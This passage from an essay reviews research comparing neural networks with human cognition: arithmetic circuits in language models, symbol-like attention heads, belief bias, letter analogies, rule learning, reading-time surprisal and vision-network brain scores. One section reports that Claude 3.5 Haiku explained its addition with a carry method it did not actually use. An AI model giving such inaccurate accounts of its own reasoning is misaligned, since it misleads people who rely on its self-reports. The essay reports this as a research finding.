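All three stored numbers as what the researchers call a helix. It combines a position on a line, which represents size, with positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The numbers 36 and 46 are at the same point on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers because they end in the same digit.

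Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models used this form by giving them sums such as 20 + 59 and replacing the internal state for 20 with the state that their helix formula gives for 36. If the formula captures what the model uses, the answer should move towards 95, and it did. In GPT-J, the best replacements raised the score of the new answer by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for copying in the real internal state. A formula with as many terms but no circles raised it by only 3.1.

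They conclude that the models add by the Clock algorithm, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the helix. They found layers in GPT-J that take in the helices for the two numbers and layers that produce a helix for the sum, but acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers' helices. That step is what would distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, which also begins with circles for the two numbers and ends with a circle for the sum.

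Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises a study of how another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The company published the details in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into *features*, patterns that respond to some recognisable property of the input or output, and traced how they influence one another. They found two main pathways running in parallel:

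- One estimates the size of the answer. Features for "near 36" and "near 60" lead to one for a sum near 92.
- The other finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to one for a sum ending in 5.

The only number that ends in 5 and is within five of 92 is 95, so this arrangement can find the answer without carrying.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, however, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing the sums. Haiku's explanation, like its answer, matches what a person might say, but it describes the wrong algorithm.

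Other researchers have found similar parts in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons for the last digit and the tens digit of the sum. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes the addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B as general and reliable, but made up of parallel calculations that are each ambiguous alone.

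These accounts are incomplete. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce artefacts. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) objects more specifically that no one has yet found a circuit in which researchers can change a digit and see the carry update correctly, so the known circuits may be only peripheral to what the models do.

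The best intervention on Haiku does not answer this objection. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active when the model works out the year of a journal article from its volume number, effectively by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the answer from 1995 to 1998, as expected. But 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1, so the tens digit should have stayed the same in any case.

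### How people add in their heads

Anthropic's researchers compared Haiku mainly with the standard written method, but psychologists have found that people often use other methods for mental arithmetic. Adults usually recall the answers to single-digit sums, as Haiku seems to, though they sometimes count, or add up to ten first and then add the rest. For 36 + 59, one person might add the tens and the ones separately, while another might add 60 to 36 and subtract 1.

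Psychologists learn about these strategies partly by asking people. These reports may be false, as Haiku's was, but psychologists can check them against response times. Robert Siegler found in 1987 that when children said they had counted up from the larger number, their response times rose with the size of the smaller one, as they would if the children had counted that way. The relationship was much weaker when they reported other strategies.

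People seem to carry when they add, since sums with a carry take them longer and produce more errors. Ansgar Fürst and Graham Hitch found in 2000 that carrying was especially difficult when people also had to do a second task that demanded attention. If Haiku adds through parallel pathways, sums with a carry need not be harder for it.

The split between rough size and exact digits does have a partial human parallel. In 1999, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues taught bilingual people a set of sums in one of their languages. They were slower to give exact answers in their other language, but no slower to pick the approximately right answer. This suggests that exact and approximate arithmetic draw on different processes in people too. But the experiment tested the two in separate tasks, so it did not show that people run both processes at once and combine the results in a single sum. Haiku's computation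 clearly differs from the method it described, but it is less clear how much it differs from what people do.

### Symbol-like mechanisms

Some studies of networks' internals have found operations that resemble those proposed for people. The best example involves rules such as ABA and ABB, where each letter can stand for any item. "Cat dog cat" follows ABA, and "cat dog dog" follows ABB. Many cognitive scientists have held that people handle such rules with *symbols*, internal placeholders that can stand for anything, like the x in algebra.

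Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made from random words, followed by the first two words of a third example. The model completed the third example correctly 95% of the time. They traced this ability to three groups of *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Heads in the early layers compare the words in each example and mark its last word as an A or a B. Heads in the middle layers predict whether an A or a B should come next, and later heads look up the word that fills that role.

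The main test used pairs of prompts such as "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat". Both end in "cat", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. The researchers copied the activity of selected heads from one prompt into the other. If these heads had stored only the word "cat", this would have made no difference, but it shifted the model towards the answer that the other rule requires. Disabling the most important heads first quickly brought the probability of a correct answer to zero. When the researchers started with the least important heads, they had to disable almost all of them to get the same result.

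This is much better evidence about the algorithm than the 95% accuracy. The match with symbols is still approximate, since the heads in the first two groups also kept some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues note that people also reason differently about the same logical problem when its content changes. They suggest that the brain may use approximate symbols too, but leave that question for future work.

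The human side of the comparison rests on behaviour and theory. Gary Marcus and colleagues reported in 1999 that seven-month-old infants who had listened to syllables in one pattern, such as "ga ti ga", looked longer when new syllables followed a different pattern. Marcus took this as evidence that infants use variables like A and B. Critics soon responded with neural networks that they argued could reproduce the result without variables. Researchers can intervene on Llama's attention heads, but they cannot do anything comparable with infants. If they say that Llama reasons as people do, they are inferring the human algorithm from behaviour.

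That inference can be unsafe even for this task. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, from scratch on ABA and ABB. In some training sets, half the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A network could then solve the problem by tracking which type of word came third, without comparing that word to the words before it.

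Li and Webb tested for symbols by swapping the average pattern for one rule with the average pattern for the other in the network's internal state at that third word. This switched the answer to that of the other rule in 98% of cases when any word could play either role in training, but almost never when every word had a fixed role. Both sets of networks were close to perfect on new problems of the type they had trained on.

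Changing the problems could expose the difference. Li and Webb reversed the roles, so that words that had always been A in training became B. Networks that had learned fixed roles with a vocabulary of only 100 words failed, while those trained without fixed roles still succeeded. With a much larger vocabulary, networks passed the reversed test even after training on fixed roles. They conclude that varied training data drives networks towards symbol-like solutions.

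Their results also complicate the comparison with Llama. The small transformers developed heads that mark words as A or B, but not the other two groups of heads that Yang and colleagues had found. Instead, they applied the rule by gradually rotating the pattern of internal activity. Li and Webb then trained networks without attention, which could not contain such heads, and swapping the patterns switched their answers every time. The swap shows that a network represents and uses a word's role, but it doesn't show how the network works out that role.

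Taylor Webb, who worked on both studies, also co-wrote *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025). The paper points out that the case for symbols in the mind has relied on abilities such as combining familiar ideas in new ways and learning quickly from a few examples. Neural networks now do these things too, so these abilities no longer show that people use symbols at the level of the algorithm.

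Llama's heads are also consistent with the opposite conclusion, that a system needs something like symbols to have these abilities and that large networks acquire these symbol-like structures in training. Griffiths and colleagues allow for this possibility, and expect the truth to be somewhere between networks that simply implement symbols and networks that do without them. They argue that researchers will need a better account of when one kind of system counts as implementing another before they can place a network within that range.

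## Comparing errors, altered tasks and reading times

Researchers cannot intervene on people's thinking as they can on a network, so most comparisons between people and networks rely on behaviour. But researchers can measure more than the number of correct answers. Errors, learning curves and response times usually rule out more algorithms than accuracy does.

In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton catalogued the faulty procedures behind schoolchildren's wrong answers in subtraction. Some children always subtract the smaller digit in a column from the larger one, whichever is on top. Others borrow a ten when they need one but forget to take it off the next column.

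| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Forgets to reduce the tens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 58 − 23 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 83 − 26 | 57 | 63 | 67 |

Children with either habit get every problem right that needs no borrowing and every other problem wrong, so a teacher could not tell them apart by their scores. Their wrong answers can reveal the difference, though not on 52 − 17, where both habits give 45. Each problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two systems seldom share a series of wrong answers by chance.

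Learning curves add more evidence, because each answer depends on what the learner had worked out by then. Response times show which problems take a system more work.

Language models complicate this, because they can pick up people's mistakes from text, as with the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle.

### Belief and logic

People judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. Many people accept as logically valid the argument that all cats are animals and some animals are black, so some cats are black. Far fewer accept that all cats are animals and some animals are fish, so some cats are fish, although both arguments have the same invalid form. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on reasoning a *content effect*.

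Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, looked for the same effect in five models: Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training, and gave them to people as well. There were three tasks:

- **Comparisons.** Given that puddles are bigger than seas, the task is to choose between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". People and models were both highly accurate, and believability made no detectable difference to their accuracy.
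- **Syllogisms.** These are arguments like the ones about cats. People and all five models did better when belief and logic pointed the same way. Their main error was to call an argument valid because its conclusion was believable.
- **The Wason selection task.** Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose the cards that could show the rule to be false, which are D and 7. Most people choose D and 3. They do better with a realistic rule, such as that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older.

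All the models did better on the Wason task when the rule was realistic, although for two of them the advantage was only marginally significant. The only people who beat chance were the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, and they did so only with realistic rules.

The similarity between models and people extends beyond accuracy to response times. A language model doesn't slow down on hard problems as a person does, so Lampinen and colleagues compared people's response times with the models' confidence, meaning how much more probable a model made its top answer than the runner-up. The models tended to be more confident on the comparisons and syllogisms that people answered faster, even after the researchers controlled for content and correctness. (Centaur's developers later used their model's uncertainty to predict response times in a similar way.) For the syllogisms,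 the link was only narrowly statistically significant. It could also have a mundane cause, such as awkward wording that slows people down and makes the models less certain.

People's and models' errors on the Wason task were less alike. People mostly chose the two cards that the rule mentions. The models chose this pair less often, and more often chose a card to which the rule doesn't apply, such as F. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that people and models may therefore arrive at their answers differently. But the main analysis corrected each answer's probability for how likely the model was to give that answer regardless of the question, and without this correction some of the models' errors looked more human.

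Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the shared content effects. The models may have learned them from text in which people reason badly about unbelievable things. Or people and models may have converged on them for similar reasons. Most of what people encounter is believable, so relying on belief usually helps them reach true conclusions. It also helps a model predict the next word, because most text is believable too.

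To decide between these explanations, they propose changing models' training data and training tasks. One experiment would train a model on text with every faulty argument removed. If the content effect disappeared, the original models had probably copied it. If it remained, copying could not be the whole cause. A more demanding version would train the model on sound arguments about an invented world where some cats are fish, and test whether it became biased towards beliefs that fit that world. Li and Webb's experiments with fixed and varied word roles were of this general kind, but much smaller.

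If the models copied the effect, they would show it whatever algorithm they used, so the match would be almost no evidence that their algorithm resembles ours. If they arrived at it independently, the match would be more interesting because it would suggest why people have the bias, but it still wouldn't establish a shared algorithm. For example, a person might judge the conclusion first and check the logic only if the conclusion seems wrong, while a network might combine belief and logic at every step.

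The result is useful even if people and the network don't share an algorithm. Psychologists have long cited belief bias and the Wason task as evidence that people have two reasoning systems, one intuitive and one deliberate. A single network can produce both the biased and the logical answers, so the behaviour does not require two separately built systems. The network may have learned an internal division of its own, but nobody has yet looked for one in these models.

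The models in the study are now several generations old. Newer models that judged every syllogism correctly would be worse models of human reasoning, because they would not show the human pattern of errors.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Altered tasks test whether an ability extends beyond examples that a model may have memorised. The best-known dispute over such tasks concerns letter-string analogies, such as "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" The usual answer is ijl, because the last letter is replaced by the next letter of the alphabet.

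In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on these problems and several other kinds of analogy. They took this as evidence of an emergent ability to reason by analogy. The obvious objection was that the alphabet and puzzles about it are very common in the training data. *Response* (2023) therefore altered the problems, for instance by spacing the letters further apart, and tested both GPT-3 and people on the new versions.

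Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell went further in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) by shuffling the alphabet or replacing it with symbols. Suppose the alphabet begins m, q, a, t, z. If mqa changes to mqt, then qat should change to qaz. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse with shuffled alphabets, while people did about as well as before. Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models could use the new alphabets at all, because a model that cannot find the letter after t will fail even if it can identify the rule behind the analogy.

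Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that language models could solve the new versions too. The models did better when they could write and run code for tasks such as counting positions in the alphabet. On this view, the earlier models had failed at counting rather than at analogy. The distinction is reasonable, since a person who understood the analogy might also lose their place in a scrambled alphabet. But people don't normally solve these problems by running a program, so the system that succeeded was less like a person.

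Newer models have largely settled whether any language model can do the task. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five of them problems in a single scrambled alphabet. The six types of problem included extending a sequence, sorting letters and repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. The letters were either neighbours in the alphabet or two places apart, and each model answered 600 problems at each spacing.

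| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart | Weakest type of problem, two places apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% | Extending a sequence, 93% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% | Repairing a sequence, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% | Sorting, 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% | Repairing a sequence, 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% | Repairing a sequence, 7% |

In the earlier study by Webb and colleagues, people solved 51.5% of the problems with the wider spacing. GPT-5.4 solved 97%, so it can't just be reciting the familiar alphabet. Critics once pointed to the models' failures as a difference from people, but the best model now differs from people on this task because it scores much higher.

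An average score can mislead. Qwen3.8-27B did better than people overall but almost never repaired a sequence. A model could average exactly 51.5% with a mix of strengths and weaknesses that no person has. Long and colleagues did not collect new human answers. Researchers would need to compare errors on each type of problem to find out whether people use the same procedure as a model.

### Learning a hidden rule

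In a Brown University study, *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) made this more detailed kind of comparison, comparing how people and language models revise their guesses as evidence comes in. The *Journal of Memory and Language* accepted the paper for its February 2026 issue, according to The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules*.

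The human data came from an experiment that Steven Piantadosi and colleagues published in 2016. People saw small sets of shapes that varied in size and colour, and had to work out which ones were "wudsy". After each set they learned the right answers. The hidden rule might be "blue or small", or something harder, such as "the same colour as another object in the set". The experiment used 112 rules, each with about 75 objects and 22 people. Loo and colleagues described the same objects to the language models in words.

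Several models were about as accurate as people. On the last quarter of the objects, people got 84% right, Gemma-7B 84% and GPT-4 81%. Loo and colleagues did not think this was enough, because a model could approximate the right answers without using anything like a logical rule.

They therefore asked GPT-4 to state its rule each time. For the 34 simpler rules, which need only words like "and", "or" and "not", its stated rule agreed with its answers 96% of the time, but its final rule was equivalent to the correct one in only 44% of cases. For the other 78 rules, which involve comparisons between objects, its final rule was never equivalent to the correct one. When the correct rule was "same colour as another object", GPT-4 proposed large circles, medium triangles and small circles that weren't green. People might also patch rules together like this, but Piantadosi and colleagues had been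 unable to get descriptions from people that were precise enough to tell.

The main comparison used learning curves. Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-7B on the human answers to one list of objects for each rule, then tested it on a different list. Its probabilities accounted for 84.8% of the variation in how many people called each object wudsy, more than the leading *Bayesian model*, a program that builds candidate rules from logical symbols and updates their probabilities with each new object. A copy of Gemma fine-tuned on the correct answers learned the rules better but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation, so learning the rules well was not enough to match people's answers.

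The fine-tuned model's accuracy often dropped on the same objects as people's did. Accuracy usually drops when an object contradicts the rule that had seemed best so far. Loo and colleagues infer that the model considers similar candidate rules to people and may search through them in a similar way. They conclude that fine-tuned language models implement "similar computations" to human learners. In The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, David Badre, who chairs Brown's department of cognitive and psychological sciences, welcomed the study because, he said, it suggests that the networks are "relying on similar underlying computations" rather than simulating people's behaviour.

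The behavioural evidence for this first step is unusually good. Its main weakness is that the model had been trained on human answers, so any match with them is weaker evidence. Loo and colleagues anticipated this and fine-tuned another copy without 20 of the rules. It fitted people's answers to those 20 about as well as before, so it had not just learned a separate trick for each rule. But on two new rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, the fine-tuned model behaved almost exactly like the original, so the transfer had limits.

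Loo and colleagues also argue that cognitive scientists should treat a language model's better fit as evidence for a theory of how people infer rules, as they did with the good fit of Bayesian models. But the creators of a Bayesian model wrote down its procedure, so a good fit supports that particular procedure. Nobody knows what procedure the fine-tuned Gemma follows. Loo and colleagues say they cannot tell from the evidence whether the model's basic concepts or its way of choosing among rules made it more human-like, and they recommend looking inside the network to find out.

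A model can also match people's average answers without describing how any of them reasons. Suppose that 60% of people are sure the rule for "wudsy" is "blue", and the rest are sure it is "circle". The group will call a blue square wudsy 60% of the time. A model that gives "blue" a probability of 0.6 and "circle" 0.4 will produce the same figure, although no person in the group was weighing two rules. This is a realistic possibility. In 2014 Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues showed that if each learner keeps one hypothesis until it fails and then draws another, the group's answers can match those of a learner who tracks the probability of every hypothesis.

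*Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) avoids part of this problem by building the search procedure explicitly. Its program keeps one hypothesis at a time, proposed by a language model. With GPT-5.2 proposing hypotheses, the program behaved like children trying to open boxes when the evidence was uncertain. It could open boxes through a series of lucky guesses without finding a rule that would work on new ones. With DeepSeek V3.2, it never found the true rule, even when it could observe everything relevant. Researchers know how the program searches because they wrote that part, but how the language model generates hypotheses is still obscure.

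Other learning tasks have favoured the Bayesian models or shown larger differences. Bazigaran and Sohn, in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used a game in which players see numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judge which other numbers belong. A Bayesian model captured people's judgments better than language models did. People could generalise from a single example and used both rules and similarity, whereas the language models needed more examples and relied more on mathematical rules. Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, found that people generalised well from a simple task, while fine-tuned models largely failed to.

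Jake Russin, a researcher in the same group who did not work on the Brown study, raised a more basic concern in The Brown Daily Herald. A model trained to predict human language is rewarded for imitating human thought, so it is hard to know whether a match with human behaviour comes from shared principles or from imitation. Lampinen and colleagues' two explanations of content effects also leave both possibilities open, and the rule-learning data cannot show which is correct.

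### Word prediction and reading times

Imitation is less of a concern with reading times, because text doesn't record how long anyone looked at each word. People read predictable words faster, so many psycholinguists have used language models' next-word probabilities to estimate how predictable readers find each word.

They usually convert the probability into *surprisal*, which is minus the logarithm of a word's probability in its context:

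S(w) = −log₂ P(w | context)

With logarithms to base 2, surprisal is measured in bits. A word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits. According to *surprisal theory*, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, the difficulty of a word is proportional to its surprisal. By one rough estimate from ordinary sentences, each bit adds 2 milliseconds of reading time, so the less expected word would take 8 milliseconds longer.

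The claim that people predict words as models do could mean that readers have expectations similar to the model's, or that they arrive at those expectations by a similar process. Reading times mostly provide evidence about the expectations.

Up to about 2020, most studies found that the better a model was at predicting the next word, the better its surprisals matched reading times. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite with newer models. They tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion weights. The human data came from 181 people who read stories one word at a time, and from ten people who read newspaper editorials while a camera tracked their eyes. In every family, the fit got worse with each increase in size.

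The larger models particularly underestimated the time people spent on names. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. A large model predicts "Tupelo", but many readers never knew where Elvis was born or have forgotten. English-speaking children encounter at most about 100 million words by age 12, whereas Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. Models also retain recent text far better than people do. When a passage repeats, models predict the repeated words almost perfectly, and people do not.

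The pattern has held up under further checks. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) ruled out one possible cause, that larger models had memorised the test passages. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading, reviews the evidence and questions whether even larger models are suitable for modelling how people process language. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports a similar decline in how well larger models predict brain scans.

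The decline also depends on which layer of the model researchers use. They normally take probabilities from the last layer, but probabilities from the earlier layers of a large model can fit reading times as well as those of a small model, or better. A large model's intermediate predictions may therefore be more human-like than its final ones. But choosing the best of many layers gives researchers another chance to find a good fit, which is the kind of freedom Roberts and Pashler warned about.

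A different explanation is that reading times reflect only simple expectations. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) compared reading times with counts of words and short word sequences in very large collections of text. The best predictors were how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. Counts of longer sequences did progressively worse. They then examined dozens of neural models at various points in training and found that the more closely a model's surprisals resembled the simple counts, the better they fitted reading times.

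Timing may explain this. The eyes usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, probably before the brain has fully combined the preceding words into a meaning. Michaelov and Levy's account leaves open that people can also use words earlier than the last one or two to predict the next. If they are right, how long the eyes rest on a word is a poor measure of everything a reader expects. We could then learn little from a large model's worse fit about whether its richer predictions resemble the ones that people eventually make.

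Their result also weakens the inference that a model uses the same algorithm as human readers because it fits their reading times well. The best neural models predicted reading times only slightly better than the raw counts did. A program could look up such counts in a table, much as Block's machine looks up its replies, without doing any of the processing that a transformer or a reader does.

### Sentences that mislead the reader

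Most text is easy to read, so it rarely tests whether prediction explains serious reading difficulty. Psycholinguists study this with *garden-path sentences*, which lead readers to a wrong interpretation. One begins "The girl fed the lamb remained calm". Most readers first assume the girl gave food to the lamb, but "remained" makes sense only if somebody fed the lamb to the girl. Writing "The girl who was fed the lamb" removes the ambiguity, so the extra time people need without "who was" measures how much the wrong interpretation slows them down.

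In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (2024), Huang, Arehalli and colleagues measured this slowdown in about 2,000 people. In sentences of this type, people took over 300 milliseconds longer in total to read the word that resolved the ambiguity and the two words after it when the sentence was misleading. GPT-2's surprisal for these words was about 4 bits higher in the misleading version. At 2 milliseconds per bit, that predicted a delay of 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

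An earlier version of the paper, *Surprisal does not explain syntactic disambiguation difficulty* (2023), reports that surprisal also did not predict which types of garden-path sentence were harder than others, or how difficulty varied between individual sentences. A different conversion of surprisal into milliseconds would therefore not be enough, because surprisal should have ranked the sentences correctly if the conversion were the only problem.

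The theory might still hold if people consider fewer interpretations at once than models do. A reader who has dropped the correct interpretation should find "remained" much more surprising. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this with networks that explicitly build the grammatical structure of a sentence. They varied the number of possible structures a network tracked at once, from one to 1,000. Limits of between two and ten increased the predicted delay, but it was still far too small. Even a network restricted to the wrong interpretation did not make "remained" improbable enough. The tightest limits also worsened the predictions for ordinary sentences, so a fixed human limit of this sort could not easily explain how people read both kinds of sentence.

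A larger eye-tracking study has since found where surprisal succeeds and where it fails. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading difficult sentences and compared them with 409 sets of surprisal estimates. Earlier experiments had shown one word at a time, so readers could not look back. In this one they could, and the researchers distinguished between times when readers moved on from a difficult word and times when they looked back.

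When readers moved on, surprisal largely predicted both the direction and the size of the delay. It did not account for how often the misleading sentences made people look back, or for how long they then spent rereading. The researchers suggest that readers look back when they notice a mistake and need to work out the structure of the sentence again, a repair that is not part of predicting the next word.

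This is better evidence for the role of prediction than a correlation on ordinary text, because the researchers worked out the relation between surprisal and reading time from ordinary sentences and then applied it to difficult ones, where it could easily have failed. The result supports the claim that readers' expectations resemble the models' probabilities during the first pass through a sentence, but it counts against the stronger claim that prediction explains all the difficulty of reading. The successes and failures were much the same for all 409 sets of estimates, which came from models with different architectures and training methods. The match therefore cannot show which of these models, if any, arrives at its predictions as readers do.

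## Comparing image and navigation networks with brains

Anderson hoped that physiological evidence could settle questions about the mind that behaviour could not. Many neuroscientists now look for such evidence by comparing activity in a network with activity in a brain. To study vision, they show the same pictures to a network that recognises objects and to a person or a monkey. Researchers can't compare the two sets of recordings directly, because nobody knows which of the network's units, if any, corresponds to which neuron. They have two standard ways around this problem.

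### Encoding models and dissimilarity tables

An *encoding model* is a regression that predicts brain activity from a network's internal activity. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, follow a typical procedure:

1. Run the pictures through the network and record the activity of the units in one layer.
2. Use some of the pictures to fit a regression for each neuron, or for each small patch of brain in a scan. The regression finds the weights w and the constant b that bring w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b closest to the recorded responses, where each z is the activity of one unit. A layer often has more units than there are pictures, so the researchers penalise large weights to stop the regression from fitting noise.
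3. Predict the responses to the remaining pictures, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
4. Divide by the noise ceiling. If the correlation is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.8, the score is 0.5.

The regression can give zero weight to any unit that doesn't help and combine the others with any weights. A high score therefore shows that a weighted sum of the layer's units can predict the brain's response, but not that the network and the brain computed their responses in the same way. The score also depends on how much data the regression has. Gokce and colleagues tested over 600 networks on eight sets of recordings, and fitting the regression to more recordings raised the scores more than any change to the networks themselves.

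*Representational similarity analysis* compares a network with a brain without using regression. For every pair of pictures, researchers measure how different the network's two activity patterns are, usually as one minus their correlation. They enter these numbers in a table, make a second table from the brain recordings, and correlate the two. The score is high if the pictures that produce similar activity in the network also produce similar activity in the brain, even if the network's activity doesn't resemble the brain's.

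Suppose that one system responds only to shape and another only to texture. In ordinary photographs, cat shapes come with fur and elephant shapes with wrinkled skin. If 0 means that a system responds identically to two pictures and 1 means that its responses are completely different, the systems give these results:

| Pair of pictures | Shape system | Texture system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two cats | 0 | 0 |
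| Two elephants | 0 | 0 |
| A cat and an elephant | 1 | 1 |
| A cat, and a cat shape with elephant skin | 0 | 1 |
| An elephant, and a cat shape with elephant skin | 1 | 0 |

With two ordinary photographs of each animal, the two systems have identical tables and a correlation of 1, though they share no features. Adding one picture of a cat shape with elephant skin lowers the correlation to 0.17. An encoding model has the same weakness. If fur and cat shapes always occur together, a unit that detects fur will perfectly predict the activity of a neuron that detects cat shapes.

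### The founding result

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared networks with neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys, an area important for recognising objects. The better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted the neurons' responses. They then built a network optimised only for recognition, without any brain data. Its top layer accounted for about half of the explainable variation in the IT responses, and a lower layer did about as well for V4, an earlier visual area.

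The network did not learn its features from the recordings, so this match was better evidence than one from a network trained to imitate the brain. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recount that researchers took the match as support for the theory that evolution had shaped this part of the visual system for recognising objects. These researchers also hoped that engineers would explain biological vision as a by-product of building better networks. The theory is about what the visual system is for, which is Marr's top level. It became less clear-cut when networks trained without object labels also predicted neurons' responses well.

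Some researchers also drew conclusions about the mechanism. Brain-Score is a public ranking of networks by their match with brains and behaviour. Its developers wrote that it scores a network on "how similar it is to the brain's mechanisms for core object recognition". Guest and Martin quote a 2014 paper's claim that its network-based model "fully explains our IT data". These claims take the first step of the fallacy, but they infer similar computation from similar brain activity instead of similar behaviour.

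### Bowers and colleagues' objections

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, argue that such scores cannot support these conclusions. Benchmarks like Brain-Score average over pictures that vary in many ways at once, so they don't show which features produced a good prediction. To find out, researchers have to run controlled experiments that change one feature at a time.

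Their main evidence comes from networks that learn shortcuts. In 2020 Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues added a pixel to each photograph in a training set, in a position that depended on the category. The networks learned to use the pixel instead of the object, even when people could hardly see it. Marin Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether a network of this kind could still resemble a brain. They added patches of pixels, placing them close together for categories to which monkeys' IT neurons responded similarly. The network's dissimilarity table matched the monkeys' about as well as that of a network trained on ordinary photographs, although the monkeys had never seen the patches. Encoding models could also be misleading. In work still unpublished in 2023, the group found that networks predicted the neurons' responses much better when the networks' input pictures contained patches, wherever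 the patches were.

These experiments prove that a network can score well using the wrong features. They don't show that ordinary networks do this, because ordinary photographs have no telltale pixels. Such photographs do have textures that go with shapes, however, and in 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that standard networks relied mostly on texture. A network classified an image of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, whereas people see a cat.

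Bowers and colleagues list many other differences. Networks can often recognise a silhouette whose parts have been rearranged but do worse if its outline is jagged, while people find the jagged version easier. People notice when one part of a figure moves from above another part to below it, but networks trained on the same figures did not. People also find it harder to judge whether two short lines are aligned when a square surrounds them, but adding a row of squares on either side makes the task easier again. Standard networks don't show this improvement.

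They also question how reliable the scores are. One network ranked in the top ten on one of Brain-Score's two tests for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and outside the top 110 on the other. Even untrained networks, which cannot recognise anything, often predict brain activity fairly well. Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner found in 2022 that networks predicted brain activity better when their own activity varied along more independent dimensions. Extra dimensions give the regression more ways to fit the brain data, so they could raise a score even if the network and the brain share no mechanism.

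Bowers's group has since argued that peer review rewards studies that highlight what networks and people have in common, a complaint quoted in Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026). A *severe* test, in the sense the group borrows from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, is one that a false claim would probably fail.

### The replies

In one of the many commentaries published with the article, James DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues replied that networks remain the leading models of vision because nobody has produced a better one. Networks can take any picture as input and predict both neural responses and behaviour, while a typical psychological model explains one effect on a small set of specially drawn figures. They had begun to turn the experiments that Bowers's group cited into Brain-Score tests, and reported that some networks already came within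 the human noise ceiling on one of them. They also objected that some of the cited studies had not tested people. One of these showed that networks could memorise arbitrary labels for about a million pictures of random static, an ability Bowers and colleagues had called superhuman.

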